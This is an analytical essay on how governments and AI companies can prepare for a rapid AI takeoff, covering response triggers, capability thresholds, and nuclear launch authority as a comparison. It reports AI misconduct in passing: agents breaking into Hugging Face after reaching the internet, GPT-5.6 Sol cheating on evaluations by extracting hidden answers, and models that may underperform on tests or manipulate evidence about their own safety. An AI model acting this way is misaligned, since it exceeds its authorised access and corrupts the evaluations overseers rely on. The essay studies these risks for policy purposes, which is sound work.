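Ordinary policymaking is slow. A new federal regulation can take two to three years from proposal to implementation. In January 2025, President Trump signed an order commissioning an AI Action Plan, which officials delivered 180 days later. During that time, the length of the software tasks that AI could complete nearly tripled. Congress can move much faster in an emergency. It negotiated and passed the CARES Act, its main response to the COVID-19 pandemic, in slightly over a week. But that law largely sent money through agencies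 that already existed, and Congress can't produce a hundred experienced model testers in an emergency session.

Hiring them is expensive. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, received between $10 million and $20 million in the 2025 financial year. Egan and colleagues recommend giving it $59.2 million a year, while Britain had set aside $88 million for its equivalent for 2026. In its 2025 budget request, CAISI's parent agency budgeted a salary of at most $164,000 for an AI evaluation post, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus equity, for a job on its own evaluation team.

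Governments can also lose a capacity after building it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks for the US government, published a severely critical report in April 2024 on a breach of Microsoft's cloud services. By early 2025 the Trump administration had dismissed the board's members while they were still investigating Chinese intrusions into American telecommunications. Prepared decisions stay formally in place for longer, but they go out of date. The US government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and did not substantively revise it for eight years.

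Egan and colleagues also recommend policy playbooks, which fall between a prepared decision and a prepared capacity. For each kind of AI risk, officials would write down which powers the government has and how to alert the people who can use them. A playbook saves the time needed to find the options, but someone still has to choose among them during the event.

### Which decisions can wait

Someone who expects a takeoff might want to put off far more than this, leaving most problems to people who will have superintelligent advisers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that waiting is sometimes sensible. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for drugs by hand today has limited value. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later, because it will probably arrive late in the explosion, but they want at least some people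 to study it now.

They think waiting is a mistake when the problem arrives before the AI that could help solve it. For example, a small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. The group would then also control the superintelligence that everyone else had hoped to consult.

Waiting is also a mistake when the chance to influence a problem comes before the problem itself. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect whether they build drone armies later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years. It also makes sense to start early when preparation takes a long time, or when a bargain, like the one between the United States and China, has to be signed before either side has won because the winner would no longer agree to it.

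Even getting help from superintelligent advisers takes some preparation. Procurement rules or worries about data privacy might keep ministers from using the best systems, or ministers might not trust those systems. If nobody deals with these obstacles beforehand, later decision-makers may not be much better informed than today's.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems, at least for a time, so that people can work out how to govern space before anyone claims it. This proposal complicates the choice between decisions and capacities because it is a fixed decision meant to keep later decisions open.

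### Where capacity falls short

A capacity still takes time to use, and a new information channel can be slow. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, would give developers seven days to report an incident to the Commerce Department, according to Rep. Lieu's office. The department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. Congress might hear about such an incident on the ninth day, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three days after they reached the internet. A seven-day duty to notify Australia would still have saved at least 22 days in the Medicare case. Such a channel is worth having for slow problems, but when there are only a few hours to act, somebody has to decide beforehand.

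Somebody also has to decide when to use the capacity. Winter and Bullock want governments to act once the need is clear, but people may disagree about when that is. Bullock concedes that he can't promise agreement on when regulating advanced AI has become a national security imperative, and one reader of his article called this the harder problem. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that, without agreed thresholds, participants spent time debating what they were facing. Reporting laws don't settle when to act either. The Future Society, a non-profit, notes that California, New York and the EU require companies to report AI incidents, but that no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

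Winter and Bullock's flexible rules include if-then commitments, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs. These commitments are still prepared decisions, so even a strategy of keeping options open has to settle some things early, including what will count as the moment to choose.

A government given new tools may look for reasons to use them, and so misuse them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should oversee the regulators, and that most of the tools they recommend are hard to abuse. A team of model testers or a law protecting whistleblowers, for example, gives a government little power over its opponents. Because of the risk of abuse, they do not recommend wider emergency powers. They cite the 2026 dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which, they say, the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime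 to punish a company over a contract negotiation.

This caution is reasonable, but a response within days may require the kind of power that they leave out. A government that did only what was on their list might understand a fast crisis very well but have no legal means of stopping it.

Capacity-building can also become an excuse for delay. It suits AI companies, which face few new duties in the meantime, and politicians, who can announce a new institute without offending anyone. Winter and Bullock answer that stricter measures, such as a treaty against frontier AI development, have no realistic chance of becoming law soon, and that people who want them can support capacity-building as well. That is fair if governments build the capacity, but they may accept the advice to avoid strict rules and neglect the rest. CAISI's 2025 budget was not encouraging. One safeguard would be a simple rule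 that takes effect if the agency still lacks staff and reporting powers by a set date.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency expects one of two crises at an AI company (all the figures here are invented). In type A, which it considers 60% likely, the company's AI systems are working against their operators, and switching them off solves the problem. In type B, which it considers 40% likely, hackers are trying to steal the company's models and the AI systems are helping to keep them out, so switching the systems off makes things worse. The agency scores a correct response as 100, no response as 0 and the wrong response as −50.

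It could decide now to switch the systems off in any crisis. The expected score is

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) = 40

It could instead build a team that can tell A from B and respond correctly to either. The team scores 100 if the window is long enough for it to work and 0 if not. If *q* is the probability that the window is long enough, the team's expected score is 100*q*, which is higher than the fixed decision's 40 when *q* is above 40%. Keeping the option open is worth at most 60 points more than the fixed decision, and only if the window is certain to be long enough.

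The agency with the 58-day decision time could estimate *q* from its forecast of the window's length. It put a 45% chance on a window between 15.5 and 58 days and 35% on a longer one. If it obtained standing authority but still needed all 30 days of deliberation during the crisis, it would take 44.5 days to decide. Assuming the 45% is spread evenly over its range, the chance of a window at least that long is about 49%, which makes the capacity slightly better than the fixed decision. Practice that cut deliberation to 10 days would raise *q* to about 70%. Without standing authority, the agency would need the full 58 days, *q* would be 35%, and the fixed decision would be better.

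The result also depends on the other figures. If the agency were 90% sure of type A, the fixed decision would score 85, so the capacity would need a *q* above 85%. If a wrong shutdown lost 200 points instead of 50, the fixed decision would score −20, which is worse than doing nothing. The example also favors the capacity by assuming that the team never confuses A with B. If the team chose wrongly one time in ten, the capacity would need a *q* above 47%.

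The agency could also build the team and keep the shutdown as a fallback for short windows. It would then score 100*q* + 40(1 − *q*), or 64 when *q* is 40%, which is better than either approach alone. This works only if somebody recognises in time that the window is short. The calculation also assumes that short windows are equally likely in both types of crisis. If the fast crises were mostly thefts, the fallback would usually be the wrong response.

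### A test for sorting measures

A designer can sort real measures by asking the following questions in order.

1. Can people wait without losing something they can't get back? If not, they should carry out the measure now. Nobody can undo the theft of a model, for example.
2. Could a well-prepared team decide and act within the window? If so, build the team and usually leave the decision to it.
3. If the team would be too slow, can anyone say now which response would be right in most versions of the crisis? If nobody can, a fixed decision is a gamble, and the money is probably better spent on prevention or faster detection.
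4. If the response turns out to be wrong, can people reverse it cheaply? If so, fix the decision in advance. Otherwise, prepare everything except the final choice and name the person who will make it.

The table applies these questions to several measures. The entries are rough judgements, and some would change with better evidence.

| Measure | Speed needed | Can people foresee the right response? | Can they reverse a mistake? | What to do |
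|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting an AI agent that has left its test environment | Minutes to hours | Usually | Yes, at the cost of an interrupted test | Decide in advance |
| Shutting down a country's large data centres | Days or less | Only partly | Not all of the damage | Prepare the option and name who decides |
| Defining which models a safety law covers | Months | Poorly | Slowly, if the definition is in the law itself | Let a regulator set and update it |
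| Hiring and training model testers | Years before the crisis | Yes, most crises would need them | Yes | Start now |
| Protecting models from theft | Before the first serious attempt | Largely | They can relax security but can't undo a theft | Do it now |
| Agreeing with a rival to share the benefits of superintelligence | Before either side is ahead | Partly | Only with difficulty, by design | Negotiate now |
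| Regulating advanced nanotechnology | Probably late in a takeoff | Poorly | Unclear | Wait, but keep some experts |

The second question includes the word "usually" because of cases like OpenAI's in June 2026. Its staff had time to deliberate after a monitoring alert, but they let the test continue, which with hindsight was a mistake. Pausing the test after that alert would have been easy to reverse, and sensible whether or not the danger was real. A company gains little by leaving such a response to judgement, even when there is time to deliberate, unless alarms come so often that it could hardly ever run a test.

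## Writing the trigger

A decision made in advance takes effect only if someone can tell when to apply it. Whoever writes the trigger has to settle what to measure, what level activates the decision, who determines that the level has been reached, how often they check, and how much time that determination leaves for the response.

Writing the trigger is fairly easy for the town below the dam. Someone reads a gauge every hour, and residents leave when the river reaches four metres, because it needs at least three hours to rise from there to the first houses. Engineers can set that level from records of past floods, and everyone agrees on how to measure the river's height. A trigger for an AI takeoff is harder to write because there are no records of past intelligence explosions and researchers disagree about how to measure AI ability.

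### What to measure

The most obvious trigger is an event, such as an AI system escaping its operators' control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of loss of control and found that they differ widely. Read literally, one US Senate bill would include any system that deviates from its operators' rules, so a trigger based on it would go off constantly. An expert statement called the Singapore Consensus requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and by then most responses would have stopped working.

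Stix and colleagues warn that vague definitions of loss of control could cause false alarms, and they propose three degrees. A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. A designer could attach a light response to a deviation, such as stopping the test, and a heavier one to bounded loss of control.

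Most existing triggers are based on capabilities, because a company can in principle measure what a model can do before it does any harm. Some use two levels. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes a framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI. Under this framework, a model that approaches a "yellow line" gets more protection and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on developing or releasing the model.

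A trigger can also be based on the pace of AI research. This is the closest measure of a takeoff, but people need time to observe a pace, and a takeoff may leave them little time.

### Level, frequency and lead time

The right level depends on how often people test. Suppose that danger begins at level *L* of some measure, that the measure doubles every *d* days, that people test every *i* days, and that they need *r* days to score the results, decide and act. In the worst case, a model crosses the trigger level just after a test. The response is still in time if the trigger level is no higher than

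*L* / 2^((*i* + *r*)/*d*)

Suppose the trigger is based on the length of task an AI system can complete, and danger begins at 160 hours (all figures here are invented). If task length doubles every 120 days, tests take place every 90 days, and responding to a result takes another 30, the trigger must be no higher than 80 hours. If progress triples in speed, so that task length doubles every 40 days, the trigger must fall to 20 hours. If it stays at 80, a model could go from just under 80 hours to about 380 between one test and the next.

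The agency could instead keep the level at 80 hours, but it would then have to test every 10 days. A threefold speedup requires nine times as many tests because the 30 days for scoring, deciding and acting stay the same.

Tying tests to progress instead of the calendar avoids part of this problem. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends lighter tests at "trigger points" such as a given amount of training compute or a stage of development. It also asks companies to define at least one risk tier that no current model has reached, and to estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier. Authorities can use the estimate to plan before test results arrive.

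### A number, a panel, or both

In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm, then at the US Federal Reserve, proposed a numerical trigger for sending money to households in a recession. It compares the average unemployment rate over the latest three months with the lowest three-month average of the previous year. Payments start if the recent average is at least half a percentage point higher. Applied to earlier data, the rule identified every US recession from 1970 onwards soon after it began, with no false alarms.

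On 2 August 2024, new figures put the rise at 0.53 points, so the government would have sent out the money if Congress had adopted her proposal. But Sahm herself said the country was not in a recession. She argued that unemployment had risen partly because unusually many people, including immigrants, had started looking for work, whereas in a typical recession it rises because companies lay people off. The economy kept growing, and by October the indicator was back below half a point.

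The Sahm rule had half a century of data behind it, and it still gave a signal that its designer thought was wrong. Any numerical threshold for an intelligence explosion would start with no track record.

An expert panel could have taken the new workers into account, but panels are slow. The committee of economists that officially dates US recessions took until December 2008 to announce that one had begun in December 2007. That delay is harmless in economic history, but a panel that slow would be useless in an emergency. The WHO's committee was much faster in January 2020, though it needed a second meeting a week after the first. Outsiders also find it harder to check a panel's judgement than a number, and it is easier to influence a dozen experts than an unemployment rate.

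Under the combined form, a panel must meet when a number reaches the threshold, and the panel makes the final decision. In August 2024, a panel with a week to decide could have heard Sahm's explanation and held back the payments. This works only if the rule includes a deadline and a default for when the members can't agree. A sensible default is for cheap, reversible measures to go ahead while expensive ones wait. The panel should also be free to act before anyone reports the number, in case the number doesn't capture the danger.

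### MacAskill's convention

In *Idea*, MacAskill (2026) applies the combined form to the start of an intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts would use technical benchmarks, investment figures and macroeconomic indicators to decide whether AI had crossed the threshold. The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month at that point and holding an international convention during the pause. Delegates would draft treaties on subjects such as limits on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't try to steal AI models, although the United States would probably have the last word.

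The threshold has to be early enough that AI doesn't yet pose a serious risk of taking over and no country is so far ahead that it can ignore the others. It also has to be late enough that politicians can see an explosion is near and AI systems can substantially help the delegates. A two-year takeoff may include several months when all of this is true. In a six-week takeoff, politicians might be convinced only after one country was already too far ahead, and then no threshold would meet all the conditions.

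MacAskill wants a threshold mainly for political reasons. AI progress is gradual, and he thinks politicians and the public would find it easier to act if the intelligence explosion had an official beginning. He also thinks a month's pause would be more useful then than earlier, because people will know more and have better AI advisers. The United States would lose its lead by pausing only if a rival were less than a month behind.

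He accepts that the plan suits only medium-speed takeoffs, which build up over several months or a few years. If takeoff is very slow, ordinary politics can deal with it, though he sees little harm in holding the convention anyway. If takeoff is very fast, it may be well under way before the delegates arrive. He considers a takeoff of days or weeks very unlikely, but suggests that if countries agreed beforehand, the pause could begin as soon as AI crossed the threshold.

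Suppose the panel needs 10 days to reach its finding and the delegates another 20 to assemble (these figures are also invented), while research runs at ten times the recent pace. AI companies would make ten months' worth of progress between the crossing and the pause if the pause begins with the convention, but a little over three months' worth if it begins with the panel's finding. To prevent those three months of progress as well, the pause would have to start as soon as the benchmarks are crossed, with the panel confirming or lifting it afterwards.

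That would increase the risk, which one reader of the proposal raised, that someone declares an explosion because AI has met a benchmark even though progress isn't exploding. A mistaken pause would delay development by a month. The greater harm is probably that governments would be less willing to pause again, so the commitment should state whether it still applies after its first use. The same reader also worried that everyone would wait for an explosion that never comes and neglect the dangers that build up from gradual progress. A convention held on a fixed date, with no threshold, would avoid both problems but might take place years too early.

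### If-then commitments

AI companies have been writing their own triggers since 2023. Anthropic (2026) explains that it built its first Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a stated capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. If-then commitments are appealing partly because people who disagree about the future can accept the same one. Someone who doubts that a capability will ever arrive gives up little by promising to respond to it.

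Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better filters against weapons-related requests, and it activated the stricter safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. It had specified those safeguards in detail but left the ones for much more capable models largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. By 2026, it thought some of the safeguards for those more capable models might be impossible for one company to carry out alone.

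The most relevant commitments for a takeoff concern AI that does AI research. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other way to cross it is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires all of the following.

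1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the normal rate. It compares the new rate with the one it would otherwise expect and with the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.
2. Automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

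Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At twice the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. This is much harder to reach than a doubling of researchers' productivity, since twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

An acceleration of this size takes time to detect. After six months, the gain is threefold at the normal rate and ninefold at double that rate. If Anthropic could measure the gain only to within a factor of three (an invented figure), it would need about six months to tell the two rates apart, and by then a year's worth of normal progress would have taken place. The words "or expects" let the company act sooner, but it would be relying on a forecast.

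OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses the same difficulty with two indicators for its "Critical" level of self-improvement. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is each new generation of models taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, for several months in a row. OpenAI has promised to halt development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. But if "several months" means three, the company will have built about three more generations by the time the lagging indicator confirms the acceleration. Only the leading indicator could give much warning, and it depends on judging what counts as a superhuman researcher.

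| Trigger | Condition | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | AI could replace the research staff, or has doubled the rate of progress | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Security and monitoring goals; outside review of risk reports with significant redactions |
| OpenAI, High self-improvement | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Stronger security |
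| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | Superhuman research agent, or a new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | The same | Halt until safeguards exist |
| MacAskill's convention | Benchmarks and economic indicators, as a guide | Expert panel | One-month US pause and a convention |

The companies' triggers rely on people to decide that a threshold has been crossed when that decision would require them to slow their own work. The companies also differ widely in what they commit to do once a threshold is crossed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's commitment at the automated-research threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. Anthropic describes those goals as public targets, not hard commitments, and the policy rewrite that introduced them also dropped its earlier pledge to pause. OpenAI's commitment to halt is stronger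 as written, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework that contains it.

Anthropic's early experience also shows that lead time is hard to guarantee. Its first policy required tests every three months and a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before models had grown sixfold in scale. Anthropic (2026) records that it finished one round of tests three days late and that its methods couldn't predict the buffer with confidence. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, weaker tests. That reason is fair in ordinary times, but a faster takeoff could use up the buffer between tests. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's own example, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. At twice that rate, it lasts about five, which is shorter than the new interval.

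### When the measure stops working

Some floods carry away the gauge. The same thing happened to one of the best-known measures of AI ability in 2026.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon by giving it software tasks, recording how long each takes a skilled person, and finding the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR put OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a likely range of 75 to 350 minutes. Within months, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder, so the measurement was already unstable, and a test suite that had been useful less than a year earlier was nearly exhausted.

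In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
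| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the last figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. If a government had set its trigger at 40 hours, whether it acted would have depended on the scoring rule. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

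That was probably right, but an evaluator who fills gaps in the data by assuming that the trend continues will tend to miss a takeoff, because a takeoff is a break in the trend.

Other measures have similar problems. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to show that the risk is low, though passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. Once AI does much of the research, it may also produce much of the evidence about its own safety, and Anthropic advises companies to consider that an AI system might have manipulated it.

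These failures become more likely as AI becomes more capable or progress speeds up. A trigger that worked well for years could therefore stop working shortly before anyone needed it.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommended a different measure. It would base shared thresholds on perplexity (how well a model predicts the next piece of text) alongside other tests. To go beyond the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) traces the idea to an essay published eight days earlier by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

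With perplexity, no one has to keep inventing harder tasks. But Pachocki accepts that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. An independent body could fix this by running the same test on every company's models. Missing the gains from reasoning techniques is a more serious weakness, because a takeoff could come partly from better reasoning.

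### Keeping a trigger usable

Using several indicators helps if they can fail independently. Three coding benchmarks may all become too easy in the same month, or the same model may cheat on all of them. A better trigger would combine one benchmark with measures that need no test, such as the time between model generations, the share of research that AI completes without close supervision, and reports from auditors or employees. Letting any one indicator set off the trigger catches more real emergencies than requiring several, but also causes more false alarms.

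People also have to revise triggers as the technology changes. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, one of them partly to clarify what doubling the rate of progress meant. Frequent revision keeps a threshold meaningful, but it lets a company raise the threshold as its models approach it. One solution is to let the company lower the threshold at any time, but raise it only on a scheduled date and with the agreement of someone outside.

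The rule also needs a fallback for when measurement fails. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whatever the threshold tests showed. That condition is much easier to judge than whether a model can replace a junior researcher.

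Another option is to change who has the burden of proof. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a coming model. "Cannot rule out" is a much easier condition to meet than "has reached", so it gives earlier warning, but if the tests are weak enough, nearly every model meets it. OpenAI's framework similarly suggests assuming a conservative upper limit on the ability of models that deliberately underperform in tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that limit could have been 40 hours or 11,400 hours. When the uncertainty is that large, the fallback should trigger a mild response, such as extra monitoring, and leave the decision on a national pause to a panel.

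A government that wanted to put all this into one rule might write the following, with the numbers as placeholders.

1. An independent body tracks four indicators: task length, time between model generations, the share of research that AI completes without close supervision, and the share of research computing power that AI directs.
2. A panel meets within 48 hours if any two indicators pass their set levels, or if the body can't reliably measure one of them. Any three members can also call a meeting.
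3. The panel has five days to decide on a pause. If it can't agree, companies must report daily and start no new large training runs for two weeks.
4. The body reviews the indicators every three months, and sooner if a model comes close to the limit of a test.

Under this rule, METR's June 2026 result would have counted as a failed measurement, and the panel would have met. It would have heard the same evidence that reassured METR and probably decided against a pause, but it could have ordered a longer set of tasks before the next model arrived.

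## Giving someone authority to act within minutes: nuclear launch

A trigger is of little use unless someone can act on it in time. The United States has spent more than sixty years preparing one person, its president, to decide within minutes whether to launch nuclear weapons. Advisers may object, but neither they nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. This is probably the clearest example of how much of a decision people can settle beforehand, and of what they give up by doing so.

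### From sensor to launch

Most of the deliberation happens long before any crisis. The president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. Military planners choose targets and assign weapons to them, and lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The resulting strike options go into the "black book", which a military officer carries near the president at all times in a briefcase known as the football. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how planners at Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces, keep the options up to date. If Russia dismantles a missile silo, for example, they take it off the target list.

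The table shows what would happen if Russia appeared to have launched missiles at the United States. Most of the times come from Knight-Boyle and from Bruce Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018). Blair was a missile launch officer in the 1970s and later became a leading critic of the system.

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines and send the data to three command centres | Almost none |
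| Assessment | Duty crews judge whether the attack is real; an emergency conference brings in more senior people and then the president | A few minutes, though ground radars may not confirm the attack until about 10 minutes after launch |
| Briefing | The head of Strategic Command explains the options | As little as 30 seconds |
| Decision | The president picks an option, asks for a different one or waits | 6 minutes or less in the most urgent cases |
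| Order | The president proves his identity with a code; the Pentagon's command centre sends an encrypted order of about 150 characters | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Launch | Crews check the order against codes in their safes and fire | About 2 minutes for missiles in silos, 12 to 15 for those on submarines |

Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the US coast about 15. If the aim is to launch the silo missiles before the attack destroys them, the flight time is the intervention window. Suppose the president waits 10 minutes for radar data, and sending the order and launching the missiles takes 5. A 30-minute flight then leaves 15 minutes for the briefing and the decision. But submarine missiles could hit Washington or the command centres much sooner, so some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes.

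The decision fits into the window only because the options already exist. Planners can write a new strike plan for a few weapons during a crisis, but not one for hundreds. Preparation also made the forces much faster. In the late 1940s, Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war, but by 1957 it needed two hours.

Even giving someone authority to act within minutes may be too slow. A 1981 Pentagon study examined an attack that began with submarine missiles while US forces were already on high alert. Officials would have had 3.5 minutes between the first missile breaking the surface and the attack on their command systems. The study found no combination of equipment and procedures that could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time.

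### Firing before or after the first explosion

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. Riding out an attack means absorbing the first warheads and retaliating with whatever survives. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that gets secret government documents declassified, the term "launch under attack" has been used in two ways. Some officers used it for a launch that waits for firmer confirmation that the attack is real, but during the Cold War the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, defined it the same way as launch on warning.

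The documents it published show that officials disagreed for decades about whether to launch before impact. Harold Brown, later President Carter's defence secretary, thought the option could help deter an attack, because Soviet leaders would have less reason to target silos that might be empty when their missiles arrived. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, reportedly told a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to buy 10,000 missiles to make sure enough survived.

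The Pentagon added a launch-under-attack option to its war plan in October 1979. William Odom, a White House aide, wanted it removed. He thought the warning systems were not good enough, and pointed out that many of the option's targets were Soviet silos that would already be empty. His boss probably did not pass his memo on. Reagan later directed that the United States should not rely irrevocably on launching on warning, but should leave Soviet planners unsure whether it would. The armed forces still stand ready to launch promptly, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, though no rule requires the president to give the order.

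### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver named the underlying problem the "always/never" dilemma in his book *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Leaders want their nuclear weapons always to work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never to work otherwise. Measures that help with one goal often make the other harder to achieve. For example, a lock that opens only with a code from Washington will stop a rogue officer, but it will also stop a loyal officer if an attack has destroyed Washington.

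The rules for launching silo missiles are a compromise between preventing unauthorised launches and ensuring that ordered launches happen. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and the missiles launch if two crews turn their keys. This stops a single crew from launching them, while allowing a launch to go ahead even if three crews refuse to take part. The Navy took longer to guard against unauthorised launches. Until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded locks to submarine missiles, a crew that had lost contact with its commanders could still physically fire them.

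Locks and keys don't solve the problem of what happens if nobody can reach the president. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower's solution was pre-delegation.

### Eisenhower's instructions

The United States had little early warning and poor communications at the time. In February 1956, Eisenhower asked his advisers to imagine a field commander whose radar shows enemy bombers about to attack him. That year he gave air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and, in late 1959, instructions for the heads of Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic, as the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) recounts.

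The permission depended on the target. In 1964, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy summarised the rules for President Johnson in a document later obtained by the National Security Archive. Senior commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting anyone if the targets were bombers high in the atmosphere or submarines about to fire at the United States. Eisenhower considered this much less serious, because few civilians would be nearby. If the enemy attacked American forces abroad, a commander had to make every effort to reach the president first. If he couldn't reach him, he could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack. If Soviet strategic forces had struck the United States itself and nobody could reach the president, the head of Strategic Air Command had instructions to attack the Soviet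 Union.

Eisenhower worked hard on the wording of the instructions because he wanted to prevent anyone from assuming the authority "through accident or misinformation", as Burr (2001) shows in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could contact the president or his successor. Only six or seven commanders would see the instructions, and Eisenhower had the deputy defence secretary meet them to make sure the commanders all interpreted them the same way. The version for Strategic Air Command, which the State Department's Office of the Historian published as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, required an approved procedure for verifying that a nuclear attack had occurred.

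Eisenhower also didn't want commanders to pass the authority on without his approval. But according to Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command as a consultant and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, the admiral in charge of the Pacific did so. The admiral's headquarters lost contact with Washington for part of almost every day, which was a reason to give him the authority. His subordinates had similar trouble reaching him, so he had the same reason to pass it on to them.

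Kennedy kept the instructions, although Bundy warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action might start a nuclear war if he couldn't reach the president. The instructions were still in force during the Cuban missile crisis. By early 1963, McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and he thought only the president should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A year later he still recommended that Johnson approve an updated version, which Johnson understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

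In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers told him that if the president died or disappeared during an attack, the standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. The orders applied whichever country had attacked, even if the attack was accidental or used only conventional weapons (Burr 2012, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*). The Soviet Union and China had been openly at odds for years, and their troops fought on the border the following March. Earlier in the decade, planners had changed the main war plan so that a president could leave China out of an attack, but they had apparently not changed the emergency orders to match. Johnson approved a more limited response, directed at the country that had attacked, and a conventional response to a conventional attack.

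Later presidents gradually withdrew the advance permissions. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials came to believe the risks outweighed the benefits. Better warning and communications also made the permissions less necessary. The last formal permission apparently ended in 1992. It had allowed the commander of North American air defence to use low-yield nuclear weapons against certain attacks if he couldn't reach civilian leaders. Some doubt remains because much of the record is still secret. In 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who claimed that parts of the system still existed.

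### Britain's letters and the Soviet Perimeter system

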